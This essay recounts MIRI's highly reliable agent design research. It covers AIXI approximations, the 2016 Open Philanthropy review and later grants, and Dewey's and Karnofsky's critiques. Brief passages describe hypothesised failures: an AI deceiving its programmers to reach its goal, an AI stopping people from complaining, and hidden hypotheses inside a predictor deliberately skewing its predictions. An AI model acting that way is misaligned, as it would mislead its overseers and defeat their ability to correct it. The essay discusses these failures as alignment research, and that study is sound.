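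For prediction, they replaced the set of all programs with a set of trees. Each tree predicts the next bit from the bits just before it, using up to 96 of them in several of the games. Simpler trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI. An algorithm called context tree weighting averages the predictions of all the trees, and the time it takes doesn't grow as the agent gains experience.

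The agent plans by sampling possible futures from its learned model instead of working through them all. It takes more samples of moves that have turned out well, the same general method that AlphaGo later used.

Veness and colleagues didn't tell the agent the rules of any game. It learned from its observations and rewards, and came close to optimal play in eight small games. These are five of them:

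| Game | Turns of experience | Sampled futures per turn | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Finding the corner of a 4 × 4 grid with no view of it | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Choosing between two doors, one hiding gold and one a tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
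| Kuhn poker, which uses three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

Pacman was much harder. The agent could see only the walls around it, whatever was in its direct line of sight, and whether food was nearby. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

This shows that an uncomputable ideal can lead to a working program whose designers understand every step. But the agent was less general than its theory, because Veness and colleagues chose how far back it looked and how far ahead it planned separately for each game. They argue that it approaches optimal play, though they admit the argument isn't completely rigorous. The argument covers only environments where the odds of what happens next depend on a fixed number of recent turns and no mistake is permanent,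 so it leaves out the permanent mistakes that mainly worried MIRI.

Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but Meulemans and colleagues note that this is false. AIXI initially favours hypotheses that can be written as shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. With a bad choice of language, AIXI might be so sure that an action is disastrous that it never tries it, and so never learns otherwise.

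Later work has taken the approximation further from exhaustive search. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions and gradually improves its estimates of how good they are. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that training a huge network to predict internet text is a limited approximation of universal compression. Prediction and compression are closely related because a predictor that gives the next word a probability of 1/8 lets you store that word in 3 bits. On this view, people have used neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's ideal on an enormous scale, though the ideal only describes what the training rewards and doesn't explain how the network makes its predictions.

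### Theories that describe part of a system

Soares thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as penalising complexity and searching a tree of moves. He preferred to cite Thomas Bayes and Judea Pearl as precedents, since their work on probability and causation is useful in machine learning. He took their success as evidence that basic theory can help with AI.

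Pearl's Bayesian networks are a good example. Describing every possible relationship between 30 yes-or-no facts takes more than a billion probabilities (2³⁰ − 1). In a Bayesian network, arrows point to each fact from the facts that directly influence it. If no fact has more than three arrows pointing to it, 240 probabilities are enough, and a person can read the diagram.

Bayesian networks came with methods for updating beliefs that computers of the time could run, and MIRI said it wasn't looking for such methods. Dewey knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Yudkowsky expected only simple ideas to carry over to real AIs, the sort that fit in three paragraphs and look obvious afterwards. By that standard, the useful part of logical induction would be the idea that no efficient bettor should be able to exploit your beliefs,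 and the algorithm could be discarded.

Kaj Sotala, commenting on Dewey's post, suggested a more modest precedent from software that does several things at once. Suppose two processes each add $10 to an account that holds $100. If both read the balance before either changes it, both write $110, and one deposit disappears. If each must wait for the other to finish, they may wait forever. Computer scientists therefore developed temporal logics for stating requirements exactly, such as "if a process wants a file, it will eventually get it". Such requirements don't cover the program's memory use or what its screens look like. Sotala thought HRAD might similarly provide requirements for part of an AI.

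This is much less to expect of the theorems, but a requirement is useful only if somebody can check it. You can't refute "it will eventually get the file" by watching the program, because the file might still come. Engineers have to reason about the code instead, which they can do because they know what its steps mean. The logical induction criterion is also about what happens eventually, so any finite record of prices is compatible with it. To check whether a trained network meets it, somebody would have to reason about the network's inner workings, which people don't understand.

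### Opaque hypotheses inside an ideal reasoner

Even a perfect inductor that took no compute to run might not give designers what they wanted. In the same comments, Christiano argued that Solomonoff's predictor and logical inductors have reliability problems like those of machine learning.

Nobody chose the programs that gain the most weight in Solomonoff's predictor, or knows how they work, and one of them may fail badly in a new situation. If two programs have made the same predictions so far, the evidence can't distinguish between them. If one is 10 bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the weight, whether or not its next prediction is correct.

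The usual guarantee for such a predictor limits its total error. Veness and colleagues prove that its expected squared errors over all time total at most *K* ln 2, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true environment. For *K* = 1,000, the limit is about 693. A wrong prediction made with complete certainty adds 2 to the total, 1 for the outcome it expected and 1 for the outcome that happened, so the predictor can make at most about 346 such mistakes on average. That is very few for an unlimited lifetime, but the theorem doesn't restrict when they happen, and even one may do permanent harm if it concerns an action that nobody can undo.

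The mistakes might be deliberate. A short program could simulate a world containing intelligent beings, who might want to influence the predictions. Dewey listed this among the problems that HRAD was supposed to solve. A logical inductor has a similar weakness because its traders are opaque.

Christiano saw two plausible remedies on MIRI's side. Researchers could learn to look inside the opaque hypotheses, or work out what makes a hypothesis fail catastrophically and exclude any with that feature. Both would probably also help with trained networks. MIRI could also borrow methods from machine learning, such as searching for inputs that cause failures, or acting only when several models agree. Christiano concluded that it made more sense to work on the problems both approaches share than on decision theory or self-reference.

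Dai replied that if Solomonoff's theory has these problems, it is probably the wrong ideal, and researchers should look for a better one instead of patching it. This is a reasonable research plan, but it implies that the existing theory isn't ready to be a component. Logical induction was already a better ideal in some ways, but its hypotheses are still opaque. Soares had warned that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates something that wouldn't work, and the same applies to approximations of logical inductors.

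### Is there a simple theory to find?

Dai's plan assumes that a better ideal exists. In September 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo called this kind of assumption "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality* quotes his definition of it as a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Fitness is essential to biology, but it depends on an organism's whole body and environment, so nobody can write a simple equation for it.

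Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness. Human reasoning is messy, and so are the neural networks that come closest to imitating it. He didn't count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, for the same reason he didn't count physics as a simple theory of biology.

People have never quite agreed on what this debate is about. Ngo later said the main question was how much the limiting case of unlimited intelligence can tell us about the AGIs that people actually worry about. Demski didn't fully take either side. In a comment that Rice and Manheim quote, he said he didn't believe in a true rationality or even a true notion of intelligence. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused, and he thought AI safety looked fairly hopeless while people were that confused. So someone can work on deconfusion without being a realist about rationality, although precise specification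 does require something close to realism.

Ngo has since changed his mind, and in 2026 he was working on agent foundations himself. When a reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, Ngo asked whether anyone before Isaac Newton would have expected a law as simple as F = ma, or anyone before Charles Darwin a theory as simple as evolution. A subject that nobody understands looks messy even if a simple theory can explain it. The theory Ngo hopes for is broader than MIRI's. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", and expects evidence from economics, sociology and politics to help with technical alignment.

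These examples show that it is a mistake to give up looking for a theory because the subject looks messy. They are weaker evidence that this search will succeed, since Ngo picked them from fields where someone found a theory, and he granted that other fields have none. Darwin's case also supports both of Ngo's positions. Natural selection is a simple theory that explains a great deal, yet biologists still can't use it to calculate an organism's fitness, let alone build an animal. A theory of intelligence might be equally simple and clear up a lot of confusion without giving engineers anything they could use to build an agent.

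## Open Philanthropy's 2016 expert review

Few people outside MIRI were well placed to judge its research, which didn't fit neatly into any academic field. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, asked four of its advisers and eight outside researchers to review it. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that solving MIRI's problems would probably do less to make advanced AI safe than other research. It still gave MIRI $500,000, and more than $14 million over the next four years.

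Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

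### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it decided to review individual results in detail. MIRI picked five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, all in HRAD. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to lean towards work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an extra researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped write.

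| Result | Topic | Outside reviewers | Internal reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's HOL paper | Self-reference | One | Two advisers |
| "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy | Logical uncertainty | Two | Two advisers |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Logical uncertainty | Two | Two advisers |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Logical uncertainty | Two | Two advisers |
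| Logical induction | Logical uncertainty | None | Christiano and Dewey |

The other three advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student, though Open Philanthropy listed only seven outside reviews. It struggled to find anyone with the right background to review the HOL paper.

Logical induction got no outside review because MIRI hadn't written it up yet and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it to Christiano and Dewey instead. The lack of outside review was a serious gap, since MIRI considered the result more impressive than its older work, and two of the other papers are mainly interesting as steps towards it.

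Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, described the different jobs of the outside professors and the advisers in an email that Soares later published. The professors would assess the arguments, how new and difficult the results were, and whether the results improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Beckstead didn't ask them about AI risk. The advisers would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, and whether more results like them would make AI safer. So the verdict that HRAD had little to offer AI safety came from Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers, not from the professors.

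Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, including many conversations with its staff. Then Beckstead, Dewey, the executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy published nine of the reviews without the reviewers' names, five by outsiders and four by advisers. The most favourable was the outside review of the HOL paper. Its reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately, because it takes rare skill in both metamathematics and programming. The reviewer thought one of those people could probably finish the programming in well under a year, but that planning the project had required conceptual leaps. The reviewer wanted MIRI to follow the paper with a working example that would impress expert programmers who had never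 used a proof assistant.

Both advisers with published reviews of this paper thought it made progress on its problem but doubted that real AI systems would have that problem. One expected AI to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped, and rated the work less promising than usual for safety research. The other rated it about as promising as other proposals. This adviser thought that most safety research depends on guesses about how people will build AI, and that MIRI's guesses were somewhat less plausible than other people's but would make its work more clearly relevant if they were right.

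The outside reviewers were less enthusiastic about *Inductive Coherence*. One asked why its conditions were the right ones to study. This reviewer also guessed that any algorithm meeting them would be about as slow as MIRI's, which takes doubly exponential time, and suspected that nobody could work out in general how close the algorithm's current estimate was to its final one. The same reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought the researchers smart but lacking "real computer science sensibilities", though the reviewer advised treating this opinion with great skepticism.

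An adviser objected that the paper was about making a reasoner strong, which is different from making it safe. A system that misses a pattern can still be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. A system could also meet the paper's conditions and still assign certainty today to something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computation. The same objection applies to logical induction, whose guarantees are also mostly about the long run.

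This adviser thought that researchers could get stronger results more easily by studying a real system. AlphaGo, for example, estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it can move to a position from which it has a winning strategy, it should rate its current position as winning too. Researchers could study how this kind of coherence improves as the program gets bigger. The adviser also listed circumstances in which MIRI's paper might matter, including a takeoff so fast that any preparation would be valuable. MIRI expected something like that, so part of this disagreement was about takeoff rather than mathematics.

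*Asymptotic Convergence* got the worst reviews. One outsider found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem and couldn't confirm that the theorem was true, but suspected that considerable effort would repair the proof. The reviewer also found it odd to assume unlimited computing power when answering a question that arises only because computing power is limited. The other outsider thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two.

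These two reviewers gave quite different accounts of the same paper. The first estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write them up correctly. The first also cited earlier papers whose theorems allow delays of unlimited length, while the second knew of no other work on such delays. An overall verdict on difficulty can't be precise when specialists differ by roughly a factor of ten about how hard a result is.

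Soares accepted many of the criticisms. Taylor wrote a note clarifying the proof, and MIRI added the clarifications to the paper. Soares agreed with nearly everything in the second outsider's review, including that the algorithm was fairly easy to come up with. But he rejected the first outsider's suggestion that MIRI should have tried the standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters who have been accurate so far. The paper contains an example designed to make this method fail. In it, outcomes come in longer and longer runs, a coin flip decides each run, and nobody sees the results until the run is over. After a long run of ones, the standard method gives more weight to the forecaster who always predicts one, even though the next run depends on a fresh coin flip.

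### The overall verdict

Open Philanthropy summed up the work as technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the HOL paper. The reviews of Kosoy's draft were very mixed. After talking to the advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

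Some of MIRI's supporters thought this was unfair. One said they would have been ecstatic if a bright student had gone off to work on AI safety alone and come back with these results. This supporter cared less about whether MIRI proved hard theorems than about whether it was building a good theory. One reviewer replied that the reviews had considered both. For example, the question of why the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* are the right ones is about the theory, and it would need an answer even if the proofs had been brilliant.

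The comparison with a student helps a funder decide whether to pay for more researchers, but difficulty is a poor measure of usefulness. In an email that Open Philanthropy saw in part before the review, Yudkowsky wrote that wherever MIRI's current solution looked hard, its researchers were "flailing around" in a subject that still confused them. If he was right, the paper that most impressed the reviewers may not have been the most useful.

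The advisers generally didn't believe that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. Their strong consensus was that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). Open Philanthropy called its own low estimate of HRAD's potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if pursued well.

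The consensus about deep learning is the finding that matters most for the hope of a transparent first AGI, but it is a conditional forecast. It assumes that AGI is built with deep learning, the outcome MIRI was trying to prevent, so Soares could accept it and still think HRAD worth doing. It weakens the other arguments for HRAD more. If the research had been likely to clear up people's confusion about AI in general, or to let them predict what a black box would do, it should have been useful even if AGI were built with deep learning.

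### Why Open Philanthropy gave anything

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year at the time. Open Philanthropy decided against this mainly because of its reservations about the research, but it thought any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year was defensible. It settled on $500,000 as the amount that best signalled its attitude.

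Open Philanthropy made a grant partly because it might have underrated MIRI's research. MIRI had worked on the risks from advanced AI for years when few others did, and Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone clearly qualified to assess the results. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, and was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Other funders were unlikely to pay for the research even if it was better than it looked.

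Most of the other reasons had little to do with HRAD. Since at least 2001, MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI the right values, and the advisers and staff generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to bring more technical people into the field, and it wanted someone to hold MIRI's unusually pessimistic view of how ordinary approaches might fail. MIRI had also started a second research agenda in May 2016, on systems descended from existing machine learning, and that work might turn out better. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

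Open Philanthropy also had complaints about MIRI unrelated to the theorems. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it. And apart from Taylor, a recent hire, MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience with machine learning.

MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far. Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, but that it probably wouldn't still be renewing its support in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

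### What MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. These are his probabilities for the outside reviews:

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very favourable review |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews, all unpublished |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
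| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two unfavourable reviews |

Soares predicted the general mood correctly, and he anticipated some specific complaints, including that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored standard simplifications. He wrongly expected most reviewers not to understand the HOL paper. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, so the gaps in the proof count against that prediction, even though MIRI could fill them.

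He expected the advisers to rate MIRI's progress on its own terms more highly than its importance for AI safety. He put the chance of a good verdict on *Inductive Coherence* at 45% for progress and 20% for importance. For the HOL paper, the figures were 50% and 15%.

More broadly, MIRI predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, an unenthusiastic review is very weak evidence that the research is bad. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed by 90% of good research of this kind and 95% of bad research, someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the research is good should go down only to 49% after one such review.

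This argument may be partly right, but any obscure research group could use it to dismiss its critics. The review of the HOL paper also counts against it. That paper is about as far from ordinary computer science as anything MIRI sent, yet an outsider understood it, described its limits accurately, and was impressed.

### A misunderstanding about the evidence

MIRI had a better complaint about which papers the reviewers read. Soares had told Beckstead that he thought of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result. MIRI was interested in how hard their methods were to combine, but the reviewers assessed the papers separately. MIRI had also offered its paper on the grain of truth problem. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, higher than for any of the others, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet the other selection criteria.

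Soares later said that he and Open Philanthropy had understood his predictions differently. Its staff took him to mean that the outside reviews would be weak evidence but the advisers' reviews would still be informative. He had meant that the papers themselves were weak evidence about MIRI's technical work, and that even the advisers would need to talk to MIRI's researchers to see why the papers mattered. MIRI was surprised when Open Philanthropy gave the advisers' reviews significant weight, and Open Philanthropy had not expected that reaction.

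Soares blamed himself for much of the confusion. Dewey had asked him how, specifically, an AI would fail if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, when he should have explained that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way. Partway through the investigation, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, and Soares found that many of his own ideas hadn't come across.

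One critic of MIRI replied that it was hard to imagine a fairer hearing. Both Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent over 100 hours trying to understand the value of its work. The critic thought that if MIRI couldn't convince Dewey, it had little hope of convincing the rest of the field. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey also argued that poor communication couldn't explain the reviewers' lack of interest, because they had described the papers accurately.

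The critic was largely right about Dewey and Christiano, who knew the programme well, but the argument is weaker for the outside reviewers. Even if they understood each paper perfectly, they could not have known that two of the papers mattered mainly because of a third result that was still secret.

### Did the advisers share a blind spot?

In 2017 Dai noticed that all four technical advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured an alignment approach based on it. People who share an outlook may all miss the same problems. Dai also compared the review with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, for which it didn't seem to have consulted likely critics, such as HRAD researchers. Two of the four advisers, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI. Dai thought this looked bad for an organisation trying to avoid bias.

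Steinhardt replied in a personal capacity. He was fairly critical of deep learning himself, but still thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea. He couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach and gradually moved towards machine learning. He agreed, though, that the published explanation of the OpenAI grant didn't reflect well on Open Philanthropy, and that people were right to demand better. He wasn't sure that appointing HRAD researchers as advisers was the solution.

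Dai answered with a list of people who had been active on MIRI's research forum but did not work at MIRI at the time of the grant, including Kosoy, Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. These three would have been awkward choices, because each had helped write one of the five results under review. The field is so small that nearly everyone who knows the work well has either contributed to it or chosen to work on something else.

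Christiano's case can support either side. He knew the most about MIRI's work and was the most optimistic about it, which suggests that the other advisers might have been more optimistic if they had known more. But he had also tried MIRI's approach and left it, which suggests that he didn't find it more promising than the alternatives.

Experts can check a proof, say whether a result is new, and estimate how hard it was to get. The outside reviewers did this reasonably well, though they sometimes disagreed. But no expert could observe whether a theory of logical uncertainty would help with a kind of AI that nobody had built yet. On that question, the review collected forecasts from a few well-informed people. Dai was right that their agreement was less impressive because they had similar backgrounds.

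### The later grants

Open Philanthropy increased its support sooner than it had expected. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It said it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety whom the field regarded as outstanding. Previously, it had found nobody of that standing who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical research. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

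The result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016 did the most to change Open Philanthropy's mind. One enthusiastic reviewer doesn't outweigh the earlier ones, and Open Philanthropy didn't claim otherwise. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, which can be enough for a funder willing to take risks. It said it wouldn't generally make such a large grant because of one good review, but MIRI also had a long history in the field and an unusual perspective.

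The new grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to go above half, so that the groups it funded would stay independent. A smaller grant of $150,000 followed in June 2018. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, it was to help programmers and other technical people considering a move into AI safety.

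Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another grant of $2,652,500 over two years. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750, more than fifteen times the original grant. MIRI (2020) calculated that this and the rest of the 2019 funding would provide $4.38 million a year for two years, roughly 60% of its expected budget.

Open Philanthropy's stated opinion of MIRI changed much less than the size of its grants did. In both 2019 and 2020 it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that the combined judgments of a committee had set the amount. The large grants were for general support, which MIRI could spend on any of its work, and in 2017 MIRI had shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy research. The grants are good evidence that Open Philanthropy thought MIRI worth funding, but they provide little evidence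 about whether it ever came to believe in HRAD.

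## The critique by Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review gave a verdict on HRAD but no probabilities. The following year, Dewey published his own estimate in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*. He thought that if HRAD reached a high level of maturity, there was about a 10% chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff had disagreed with many points in a draft, and he thought it very likely that some of the essay was wrong, though he couldn't tell which parts. He published it anyway so that people could respond to a definite position.

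### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, and it wanted a theory of how to give an AGI a "Friendly" goal, meaning one reasonably in harmony with what humans want. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, which he then helped to run, wouldn't recommend the institute to donors. He thought that switching on the institute's AGI would have more than a 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if the institute had a formal argument that the AGI was Friendly and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. The argument might define safety wrongly, or the AGI might have a good goal but a flawed model of the world. He also thought that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results.

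Karnofsky preferred what he called a tool, such as Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on it. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action and have the program explain its plan instead. Karnofsky thought this should be the default picture of how AGI would work. Such a tool might also help people design a safe agent, which could make any earlier theory of Friendliness unnecessary.

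He also argued that a theory of Friendliness would be usable mainly where designers had a safer option, a problem that applies to any hope for a transparent AGI. If designers understand a system well enough to choose its goal deliberately, they can presumably make it report its plans instead of carrying them out. If the system is a black box, such as a copy of a human brain that nobody understands, they may not be able to do either.

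According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, Yudkowsky replied that a tool AI would be far from trivial to build and wasn't obviously how people should or would build AGI. Explaining a plan is also hard. If a program recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check why it would work, and somebody has to specify what counts as an honest and useful explanation. The writer Gwern Branwen added that agents would be more intelligent and more economically valuable than tools. This is a good answer to the dilemma, because designers who can build an AI that doesn't act may still have strong reasons to let it act.

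Karnofsky at first suspected that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying, and that the tool–agent distinction might be one of them. He explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he changed his mind as he got to know the field. By the time Dewey wrote, he and Karnofsky both took the danger seriously, and the dispute with MIRI was over what to do about it.

### The case as Dewey understood it

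Dewey and Karnofsky reconstructed MIRI's argument together:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people won't be able to intervene in many plausible systems once they are capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. So designers without such an account will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe, and they should start by developing one.

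Open Philanthropy's staff had tried to write down more detailed arguments, but these didn't persuade them or seem to capture what MIRI believed. Dewey compared the simple version to the case for basic science. Michael Faraday, James Clerk Maxwell, Albert Einstein and Turing all worked on things that lacked a satisfying explanation and discovered truths nobody could have predicted. Basic science also helps engineers state guarantees precisely and design better tests.

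He accepted much of this. He agreed that AIXI, Solomonoff's predictor and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, for most or all of the reasons MIRI gave. He agreed that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, but not that minor mistakes generally would be. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had some description of what it was doing that made them confident it was aligned, but he didn't think the description had to come from HRAD.

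Soares called the reconstruction a decent summary, but thought it overemphasised problems that nobody could foresee. MIRI had specific kinds of failure in mind. A system might choose extreme solutions that its designers never considered. Its goal might match the intended one only while the system is weak. For example, an AI that aims to minimise complaints might begin by improving the service and later find ways to stop people from complaining. A system might also mislead its programmers because their false beliefs help it achieve its goal.

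MIRI still didn't match each research problem to a particular failure. Soares expected that a better understanding of, say, how to reason about actions not taken would make AGI easier to understand in general, which would help with deception and many other problems at once. This is a reasonable defence of basic research, but it makes HRAD harder to evaluate. Because the theory's benefits are supposed to be general and to come later, researchers can't test it as they would a fix for one failure, by trying it on a system that has that failure.

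### Would the theory apply to real systems?

Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%, partly because he knew of no case where a complete axiomatic description (a set of axioms that fully defines some aspect of reasoning) had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. Veness and colleagues had built their Pacman player from AIXI, but Dewey was looking for cases where such a description had prevented a problem, and nobody had shown that AIXI had done so for the Pacman player.

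Dewey's best evidence for AIXI's usefulness was that two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him it was a useful source of inspiration. He thought a theory of logical uncertainty might be useful in the same way, but MIRI was claiming much more. He considered it possible that too few people had tried to apply such theories, but thought it more likely that the approach wasn't very promising. In his view, researchers who had tried to describe modern machine learning in these terms had generally learned less than other theorists and experimenters.

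He also expected that turning the theory into a program would be hard. Any practical system would have to approximate the theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. He thought that even if a neural network does approximate Solomonoff's predictor, knowing this might not help anyone tell when the network will fail.

Soares replied that people often need basic theory to know which mathematical tools suit a problem, and to tell whether they are making progress. He expected a good account of logical uncertainty to be as useful to machine learning as Bayesian probability already was. He also thought methods for directing a system's reasoning at the right problem would be especially hard to improvise late in development. Designers who understood only the empirical side of their systems would have to make many key decisions by guesswork.

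Dewey's doubt was at least partly testable. He thought that if HRAD was going to apply to advanced AI, some of its early results should apply to existing AI, especially if the two were similar. He said that successful attempts to apply HRAD were most likely to raise his estimate. One suggestion in the comments was to start with AlphaGo, whose guesses about who will win are a case of logical uncertainty, and see whether HRAD could help explain how such a program might go wrong.

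Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't resemble the machine learning of 2017. MIRI hoped to make that happen, and Dai argued that HRAD might let people push mainstream research away from opaque designs. Another commenter thought this very unlikely to work, and complained that MIRI had given no good argument for expecting fundamental insights to yield AI that was simply better. Engineers would have a reason to give up opaque methods if a theory helped them build something better, but Dewey couldn't find an example of a theory that had done so.

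### The shortage of advocates

HRAD also had fewer strong supporters among AI researchers than Dewey would have expected if it were very promising. He thought a reasonable number of them should recognise good basic science about AI even if its style was unfamiliar. Open Philanthropy's advisers had reviewed HRAD unfavourably. Dewey considered them among the best-qualified outsiders and gave their opinion more weight than any other evidence on this point.

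Other parts of MIRI's agenda had attracted researchers, even though MIRI worked outside academia and wrote in an unusual way, which might have put people off. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, had made value alignment a central theme of his work. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI were publishing on how to specify values and how to get an AI to accept correction (corrigibility).

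Dewey himself gave a counterexample, MIRI's work on decision theory. He was fairly sure it was a very significant step forward for philosophy, mostly because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated it had told him so. Yet it had few advocates among professional philosophers, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't extend this explanation to HRAD as a theory of AI because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied it closely and been impressed.

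One commenter who worked in machine learning thought the field's silence meant very little, since most researchers had never heard of the problems. Dewey said he didn't know how many strong advocates it would take to change his mind. One advocate's praise for logical induction influenced Open Philanthropy's next grant, but one was probably not enough to persuade Dewey.

### Learning to reason from humans

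Dewey's remaining reservation was that he saw a better option. Most machine learning trains a system to produce some result, and the system learns how to make decisions as a by-product. Dewey wanted people to train the reasoning directly, so that its steps matched what humans had demonstrated or approved. He took the idea largely from Christiano, but meant it to cover a broader range of approaches. If it worked, a very harmful decision could come only from a series of steps that people endorsed.

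Under this plan, nobody has to settle the right theory of probability or decision-making beforehand. Humans manage without one by using rules of thumb and sanity checks, which an AI could learn from them. It could also learn to recognise unfamiliar or high-stakes situations, and then act cautiously and consult people more.

Christiano argued that the AI wouldn't need to understand human values perfectly, since even a vague understanding is enough to know that the user doesn't want to die. An AI with a roughly correct picture of human preferences would ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would let them correct its remaining errors. Christiano also explained how such a system might surpass its teachers. A person spends an hour on a task and trains an AI to do it in milliseconds. The AI then spends an hour on something harder and trains its successor to do that in milliseconds.

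Dewey's alternative depends on people being able to tell whether the system really reasons in the approved way. A network might learn to produce acceptable-looking steps while something else determined its decisions, so the alternative needs some of the transparency that MIRI wanted. One commenter worried that small errors would compound from one generation to the next. The commenter also suggested that humans might be fairly safe only because their mental resources are limited, in which case a much more powerful version of human reasoning might not be safe.

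Dewey was about 75% confident in this part of his argument. He admitted that his arguments were loose and that people had done little work on the subject. An AI far more powerful than a human might be much harder to align if it used learned rules instead of formally specified ones. Some parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might also be necessary.

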